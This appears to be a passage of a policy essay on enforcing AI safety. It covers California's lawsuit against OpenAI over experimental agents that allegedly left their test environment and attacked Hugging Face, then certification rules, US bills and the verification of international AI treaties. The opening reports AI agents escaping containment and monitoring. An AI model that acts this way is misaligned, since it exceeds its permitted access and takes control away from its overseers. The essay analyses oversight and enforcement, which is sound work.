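California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. A breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law, so SB 53 may still be relevant to the case. But the attack apparently fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and relying mainly on older laws avoids that problem.

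According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that, weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it. In July, OpenAI said that its own security team had also noticed the activity. Both accounts could be true if the team saw the activity without recognising what it was.

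"Constant oversight" is probably the state's strongest example of a false statement. If logs show that nobody was watching for days, the claim was false. "Strict control" is vaguer, and OpenAI could argue it is closer to puffery. Whether OpenAI ignored warning signs or missed them would be crucial in a fraud case that required knowledge, but it matters less here because the state needs to show only that the assurances were likely to deceive people.

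Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. The gap alone doesn't show that OpenAI made a false claim, because it may have presented the 27 as examples, which would give readers no reason to think the list was complete. But if it implied that there were no others, the list was misleading even though every item on it was accurate.

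The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total for both entities would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who saw a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. Those orders may matter more than the money, provided the court specifies what adequate monitoring is.

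The complaint, whose allegations remain unproven, also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI has responded publicly that it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). In August, it had said it was isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. These improvements are relevant to what a court should order now, but not to whether the earlier assurances were true.

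### Making executives sign

When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, while the executives who made the false statement may lose nothing or even keep the bonus they earned by releasing early. Florida has tried to hold an executive liable under ordinary law. Its June 2026 suit over ChatGPT names Sam Altman personally and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September, and Digital Policy Alert lists the request as still under deliberation.

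After the Enron fraud, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify its financial reports. They must also certify that they have evaluated the internal controls meant to bring problems to their attention. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. If the false certification is wilful, the maximums rise to $5 million and twenty years.

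A rule that punishes executives personally for false safety claims can deter them even when the company's fine is far too small. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of a developer, and a lie makes the company $500 million more valuable, so the executive gains $500,000. With a 10% chance of exposure, a personal fine of $5 million cancels that gain on average, before counting the risk of prison. A founder who owns 10% gains $50 million, so the threat of prison has to provide most of the deterrence.

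Sarbanes–Oxley carries heavy penalties, but its enforcement record is weaker. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to face trial under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to their parts in a $2.7 billion accounting fraud and prosecutors used their testimony. A rule that punishes executives only for what they knew gives them a reason to avoid finding out, and more junior signatories may take the blame.

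The duty to evaluate internal controls partly solves this problem because an executive who never asked can't truthfully certify the evaluation. A safety law could copy this duty by requiring the chief executive to certify that they read any written objections before release and that the head of safety reported directly to them. The head of safety could certify which tests the company ran, on which version, and when.

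The law should require people to certify narrow facts about a model, rather than that the model is safe. Accountants have detailed standards for judging whether a set of accounts is fair, but no comparable standard exists for judging the risk of losing control of a model. Threatening prison for getting that judgement wrong would mostly drive careful people out of the job.

### Two proposals in Congress

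The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is not yet law. It would require large developers to follow their published frameworks, as SB 53 does, and to have an independent auditor check every year whether they had done so. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other.

Very large developers would also need an assessment by a licensed verifier. These are developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give verifiers a reason to put their objections in writing, where a prosecutor could later find them.

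The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is killed or injured. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack if the models involved were large enough. The bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations and lets officials raise it but not lower it. Officials should be able to do both, because better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability.

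Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce that could set enforceable standards, and would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October, according to Mills.

A daily penalty gives a developer a reason to correct a violation quickly, but it is weaker against a lie that pays off before anyone discovers it. A single violation would cost up to $7.5 million if it lasted 30 days and up to $91 million if it lasted a year. It would have to last 2,000 days for the penalty to match a gain of $500 million. The penalty would be much stronger if each false statement or untested model counted as a separate violation, or if the board could also take away the gain.

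### Whether punishment teaches companies to say less

Punishing false claims may lead companies to make fewer claims. Suppose a developer publishes 40 precise statements about its tests, and each has a 2% chance of containing an honest error. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, so a cautious lawyer would cut most of them. A good-faith defence only reduces this problem, because it protects the honest developer from a penalty but not from the investigation.

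Some companies already seem to be writing less into their binding documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher says that the binding document defines tiers of risk without binding safeguards for them, and that the detailed promises remain voluntary. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. OpenAI, by contrast, promised specific tiers in its binding framework and faced a complaint when they didn't appear.

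Companies may also look less carefully for danger. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under that policy, a worrying test result could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But a company with weaker principles could respond to the same pressure by running an easier test and truthfully reporting that it found nothing.

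A law against false safety claims needs to be paired with a duty to disclose safety information. SB 53 and the AI Act already impose such duties, and both set the same maximum fine for failing to answer as for answering falsely. This is sensible, because a developer with a bad result would otherwise choose whichever carried the smaller fine. But SB 53 still lets a developer file a required document that contains very little information.

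A legislature can fix this by listing the questions developers must answer. For every release, it could require the developer to name the model version, the tests it ran, who ran them, the dates, the results and any objections from its safety staff. The developer could answer "We did not test for this", but could not leave an answer blank. It could give the more sensitive answers only to the regulator. To stop developers from choosing easier tests, the law would also need to set minimum requirements for the tests or have an outside evaluator choose them.

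The US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies disclose information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that parts of a California law were probably unconstitutional because they made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A law requiring an AI developer to report dates, versions and test scores is probably less vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than one requiring its opinion of catastrophic risk. Claims about such facts are also the easiest for a prosecutor to prove false.

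## Inspecting and sanctioning a state that may cheat

Fines, recalls and prison sentences depend on a court that can make the guilty party obey, and no court can do that to a state. A government that breaks a treaty on AI can refuse to answer questions, keep inspectors out, or announce its withdrawal. Other governments must then decide how much they will risk to enforce the treaty, and some of them may be cheating too. No treaty limits frontier AI yet, so the evidence on enforcement comes from weapons treaties.

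### What inspectors might give away

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons, when arms races are expensive and the same balance of power could often be kept with fewer weapons. They argue that inspections have to be open enough to reveal cheating, but not so open that they help the other side attack. For example, inspections that reveal where a state keeps its missiles also help a rival target them. If no level of openness meets both conditions, the states go on arming. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the rivalry between the great powers before the Second World War, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991.

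In Gan's example of two countries that pause frontier development, a detection probability of about 32% was enough to deter cheating. Suppose each visit to a data centre has an independent 5% chance of exposing a violation. The treaty then needs eight visits a year, because 1 − 0.95^8 is about 0.34. If the inspected state thinks more than five visits would reveal too much about its military computing, the two sides can't agree on a number. If better instruments raise the chance to 10% per visit, four visits are enough and a deal becomes possible. Devices and proofs that reveal only whether a state complied could therefore make a treaty possible by reducing what inspectors need to see.

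For commercial data centres, the problem is probably milder than it was for missiles. Satellites can already find the big ones, so a visit doesn't reveal their location. A visitor could still learn how to cut the power or cooling, or where to plant malicious software. For military data centres, the problem may be as bad as it was for missiles. It affects the United States as much as China, since each would have to admit the other's inspectors.

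### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it within a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments were suspicious but could not visit the site.

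Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, partly over access to Russian military laboratories.

The programme also suggests that a treaty may not be able to rely on employees to report violations. Tens of thousands of people worked in it, yet outsiders had to wait for one senior defector to report it. Some employees believed that the United States also had a secret offensive programme, although it had ended its own in 1969. Without inspections, the United States could not prove that it had stopped.

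Governments later tried to add inspections. In 2001 the United States, which had been the victim of the Soviet violation, rejected the draft, arguing that it would endanger national security and confidential business information without catching cheats. American officials may have been right that the draft would not catch cheats, but their objection was also the one Coe and Vaynman describe.

### Iraq and the inspectors

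Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much greater powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the undeclared work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that the IAEA had been visiting. The earlier inspectors had little power to look beyond what Iraq showed them.

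The discovery led the IAEA to approve the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it have to declare much more about their nuclear activities. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations, often with 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may reveal traces of nuclear material. The protocol improved inspections, but states can decline it. Iran applied it for several years and stopped in 2021.

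Iraq is also the best example of inspectors being used as spies. After the war, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing the inspections. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq's complaint that the inspectors were helping its enemies was therefore partly true, though Iraq had also been hiding weapons.

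By 2003 Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. American investigators concluded in 2004 that it had destroyed most of them in 1991, secretly and without adequate records, and that Saddam Hussein had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq still had any. Iraq could not prove that it had complied, and the United States invaded partly because it believed that Iraq hadn't. A treaty on AI should therefore require states to keep evidence when they dismantle a data centre or delete a model, because inspectors can't examine either one afterwards.

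### The inspection nobody requests

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party suspects. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives every member the right to request one anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote to stop it, so the accused state and its allies can rarely block it. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the right to do so is, on paper, one of the strongest powers in arms control.

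The Syrian case is the most discouraging. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the treaty's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons again in 2017. No government asked for a challenge inspection, and Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The treaty's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

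States are reluctant to request inspections partly because an accuser may have to reveal how it knows, and because the accused can demand an inspection in return. A clean result also hurts the accuser politically, even when it is weak evidence of compliance. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is in violation, and an inspection would find a violation half the time if there is one. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should still be about 67% sure (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2)), but the accused will announce that the inspectors have cleared it.

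### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes the treaty's intrusive inspections. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

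The inspections ended in 2001, but the ban remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and later said that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres. The most substantial of Russia's own accusations was that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles that the treaty banned.

Neither country accepted the other's evidence. In January 2019 Russia put the missile's canister and launcher on display, but the display could not establish the missile's range. The United States suspended its compliance the next month, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended in August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned. The test used a launcher of the same general type as those in Romania, though American officials said those were configured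 differently.

The American accusation was probably correct, and NATO governments supported it. But five years passed between the public accusation and the end of the treaty, and by then Russia had deployed the missile. There were no inspectors left and no neutral body to judge the dispute, so each government had only its own intelligence and the other's denials. Disputes under an AI treaty would be harder to settle, since both sides at least know how to measure a missile's range.

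### A complaint under the 2025 draft

The most detailed procedure for AI is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary from MIRI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring.

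Suppose one member suspects another of training a forbidden model:

1. The accuser notifies the accused, the Council and the head of the technical body.
2. The accused acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and answers it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer.
3. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can ask the Council for help, including a challenge inspection.
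4. The Council has to approve the inspection by consensus.
5. The accused must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime other countries may watch the site, and officials may search people and vehicles that leave it.
6. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

Both sides must accept the inspectors, which addresses the fear of spies. The technical body would keep lists of people already approved to avoid delay. Inspectors may pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

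The fourth step is the weak point. Because China and the United States both sit on the Council, which decides by consensus, either could block an inspection of itself. The procedure would work best against countries that neither of them wants to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, although nobody has used it.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting the two countries run their own verification. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives, unfiltered, and members promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other means of observation. In practice, American and Chinese intelligence agencies would check each other and use the formal procedure mainly to present what they found.

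The draft also limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country, which protects states from harassment. But if analysts have narrowed a hidden data centre's location to 200 sites, twenty random inspections have only a 10% chance of including the right one. They would have to cut the list to about 60 sites to reach the 32% in Gan's example, and even that assumes inspectors always recognise a violation.

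### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, along with data that companies volunteer. An anomaly in computing would automatically trigger an inspection. This would spare governments from having to accuse each other, which they are reluctant to do. Their study draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties.

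The organisation would employ its own inspectors. In the database, treaties between two states used inspectors from the other party 95% of the time, but that arrangement would be unmanageable among a hundred countries. Organisations with their own inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. An accused state would find it harder to dismiss findings from the organisation's inspectors as an enemy's propaganda.

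The proposal would probably have helped in Syria, where the obstacle was political, but it needs a good trigger. Suppose the network monitors 500 data centres in one country, and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. That produces 60 false alarms a year, three times the number of challenge inspections the MIRI draft allows. A state could also cause harmless anomalies to use up the inspectors' time. The organisation would do better to ask the operator for an explanation first, and send inspectors if the explanation is missing or doesn't fit the data.

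Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with weapons is imperfect. Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge what a model can do. Protocols for chemical inspections have lasted since 1997, but AI changes every six to 24 months. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Pay is the easiest of these problems to solve, because a hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier data centre.

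### Catching the violation in time

A state that finishes a forbidden model can keep it whatever happens afterwards, because the weights fit on a few storage devices. Enforcement therefore has to interrupt the project before the model is finished.

Suppose a state starts building a secret data centre on day 0. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre yet took about four months, so training could begin on day 120. If training takes 100 days, and further training and preparation take another 60, the state can use the model on day 280. A foreign satellite photographs something odd on day 90, and everyone then follows the MIRI draft. The deadlines for answering and for access come from the draft, and the other delays are invented.

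| Step | Days it takes | Day it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts become confident enough to complain | 60 | 150 |
| The accused answers | 5 | 155 |
| The Council approves an inspection | 14 | 169 |
| Inspectors get in | 1 | 170 |
| They report a violation | 10 | 180 |
| If the state gives in: the chips go off | 10 | 190 |
| If it refuses: governments agree on sanctions | 30 | 210 |
| Sanctions begin to hurt | 180 | 390 |

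Switching off the chips on day 190 stops the project with 30 days of training left. Sanctions begin to hurt 110 days after the model is ready. For them to hurt by day 280, the analysts would have had to notice the site 20 days before construction began. Sanctions can therefore deter a state that expects them, but they are nearly useless for stopping a project already under way.

Even the successful route takes 100 days from the photograph to the switch-off, so somebody has to notice the site by day 120, when training starts. If an automatic trigger removed the 60 days of analysis and the 14 days in the Council, the rest would take 26 days, and an alarm as late as day 194 would be soon enough. The 36-hour and five-day deadlines are sensible, but most of the delay is in the steps that have no deadline.

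A state that already has a monitored data centre could cheat without building another. It could expel the inspectors, start training the same day and have its model 160 days later. Other governments would know at once and would need a response that works within about five months. Scher and colleagues considered the option of destroying the world's AI chips, after which a cheating state might need a decade or more to rebuild, but decided that the benefit didn't clearly justify the loss of useful computing.

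### What other states can do about it

More monitoring is the mildest response to a violation, and it suits one that may have been a mistake. But it requires the accused state's cooperation, and cameras at a known site can't detect violations at an unknown one.

Surrendering hardware goes further because it removes the means of repeating the violation, though the state keeps the model and what its researchers learned. The draft also envisages mechanisms that could disable chips remotely, so inspectors would not have to negotiate entry to the site. But a state building a secret data centre would use chips without these mechanisms.

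Chip controls affect states that depend on imports, and they work slowly because the chips a state already owns keep running for years. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China for its own reasons, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the newest restrictions as a strain on the two countries' fragile détente. A punishment that a state suffers whether or not it complies gives it no reason to comply. If existing controls already keep out 80% of the chips China would like to buy, a complete ban would cut off only the remaining 20%. Offering to relax the controls in return for inspections might achieve more.

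*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using a threat earlier, before a deal is signed. It argues that China won't agree to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat is meant mainly to get China to negotiate, but trade restrictions could also punish a later breach, provided the United States lifts them once China has signed. China can throttle too, since it refines most of the world's rare earth metals and restricted exports of some of them in 2025. Each country could hurt the other badly, so the threats are believable, but carrying them out would harm both.

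A state can suspend its own compliance without anyone's permission, so this is the response a cheat should most expect. It worked out badly for the INF Treaty, and it could be worse for AI. In Gan's example, a return to open racing harms the country that suspends its compliance as much as it harms the cheat. If the main danger is that somebody loses control of a powerful model, a second reckless project makes everyone less safe. A limited suspension would be better. For example, the injured state could be allowed the same amount of extra training as the cheat, until the cheat readmits inspectors.

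The MIRI draft allows "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including sabotage by hackers and air strikes on data centres. It cites the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The acting state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The United States and China, which have nuclear weapons as Iran did not, seem very unlikely to keep that promise after an attack on their own territory. The threat of attack also gives a state that complies another reason to hide where its chips are.

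### Leaving the agreement

A state can avoid many of these responses by withdrawing first, which most arms treaties allow. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties usually bars a state from leaving unless the parties intended to allow it, but this rule matters little if no court can enforce it.

North Korea used the NPT's withdrawal clause to its advantage. In 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of sites where it suspected undeclared plutonium. North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months' notice ran out. In January 2003 it resumed the withdrawal and said that only one day of notice remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea has kept its weapons.

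The right notice period for withdrawing from an AI treaty depends on what it is meant to protect. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the departing state would hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The state would remain subject to Protective Actions after leaving. Finke recommends four months, because a member may need to leave quickly if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. That is shorter than usual, at about the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers had examined.

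If the departing state keeps its chips and starts training the day its notice expires, it has a model 280 days after giving four months' notice, or 525 days after giving 12 months' notice. The longer period seems better for a treaty between the two leading powers, since each would fear the other's exit more than a newcomer's progress. But Finke is right that states won't join a treaty they can't leave, and requiring them to give up their chips when they leave could easily stop them from signing. Finke also expects reputation to be the main reason for great powers to comply if nobody has the technical means to stop them, but a state leaving to build a decisive lead may not care much about its reputation.

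### Where governments stand

The United States and China agreed on an incident channel during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The two countries also set up a regular dialogue and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The visit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

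The channel could help in an emergency. If an American model accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the breach wasn't an attack. But each side can only make claims over the channel, and neither has promised to let the other check them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

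In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. They also reached an understanding that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Compliance with that understanding would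 be extremely difficult to verify, because an outsider can't tell from a missile's flight whether a person approved the launch.

Xi's call for coordination sounds more favourable to a treaty, but it does not commit China to admitting inspectors. It is also an easy call for the country that is behind to make, since the country that is ahead would lose more from a pause. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved.

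Smaller countries have asked for more. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards in tests. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to the Finnish president's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission had joined by the next day. Its supporters want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international body to oversee them. Such a body could develop inspection methods and train staff before the great powers join, but it would have little to inspect in the United States or China until then.

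### Whether a verifiable deal is possible

The pessimistic view is that neither great power could ever be sure enough that the other was complying. Coe and Vaynman's problem limits what inspectors may see, and better algorithms keep shrinking what they have to find. Distrust makes both problems worse. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange with a counterpart in Beijing. Told that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban crisis of 1962 to work towards coordinating on nuclear weapons, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets. One conversation is weak evidence of Chinese policy, but a Chinese official could reasonably hold that view.

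Each country also has its own reasons to suspect the other. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a successful secret project could let China catch up or let the United States double its lead. China can silence its engineers and journalists more easily than the United States can, and the United States probably has more chips among which to hide a forbidden training run. A country with five times as many chips as its rival needs to divert only one-fifth as large a share of its chips for the same run.

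Scher and colleagues believed in late 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they warned that progress in AI could change this and that the political will didn't exist. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, is more hopeful about the politics. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), it argues that the two countries could begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research, which might allow them to keep AI under human control even while they compete.

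Much of the disagreement is about how much a deal has to cover. The pessimists are probably right to doubt a ban on all dangerous research, which would have to reach even a few people with a single server. Their doubts are less convincing for large, known data centres. Americans and Soviets monitored each other's factory gates for years while aiming thousands of nuclear warheads at each other, and inspectors can measure more at a data centre's power lines and network cables than they could at a gate. Each country could start by letting the other monitor one commercial data centre from outside, where both had agreed to stage cheating attempts. The trial would put few secrets at risk and show how many of those attempts the monitors caught.
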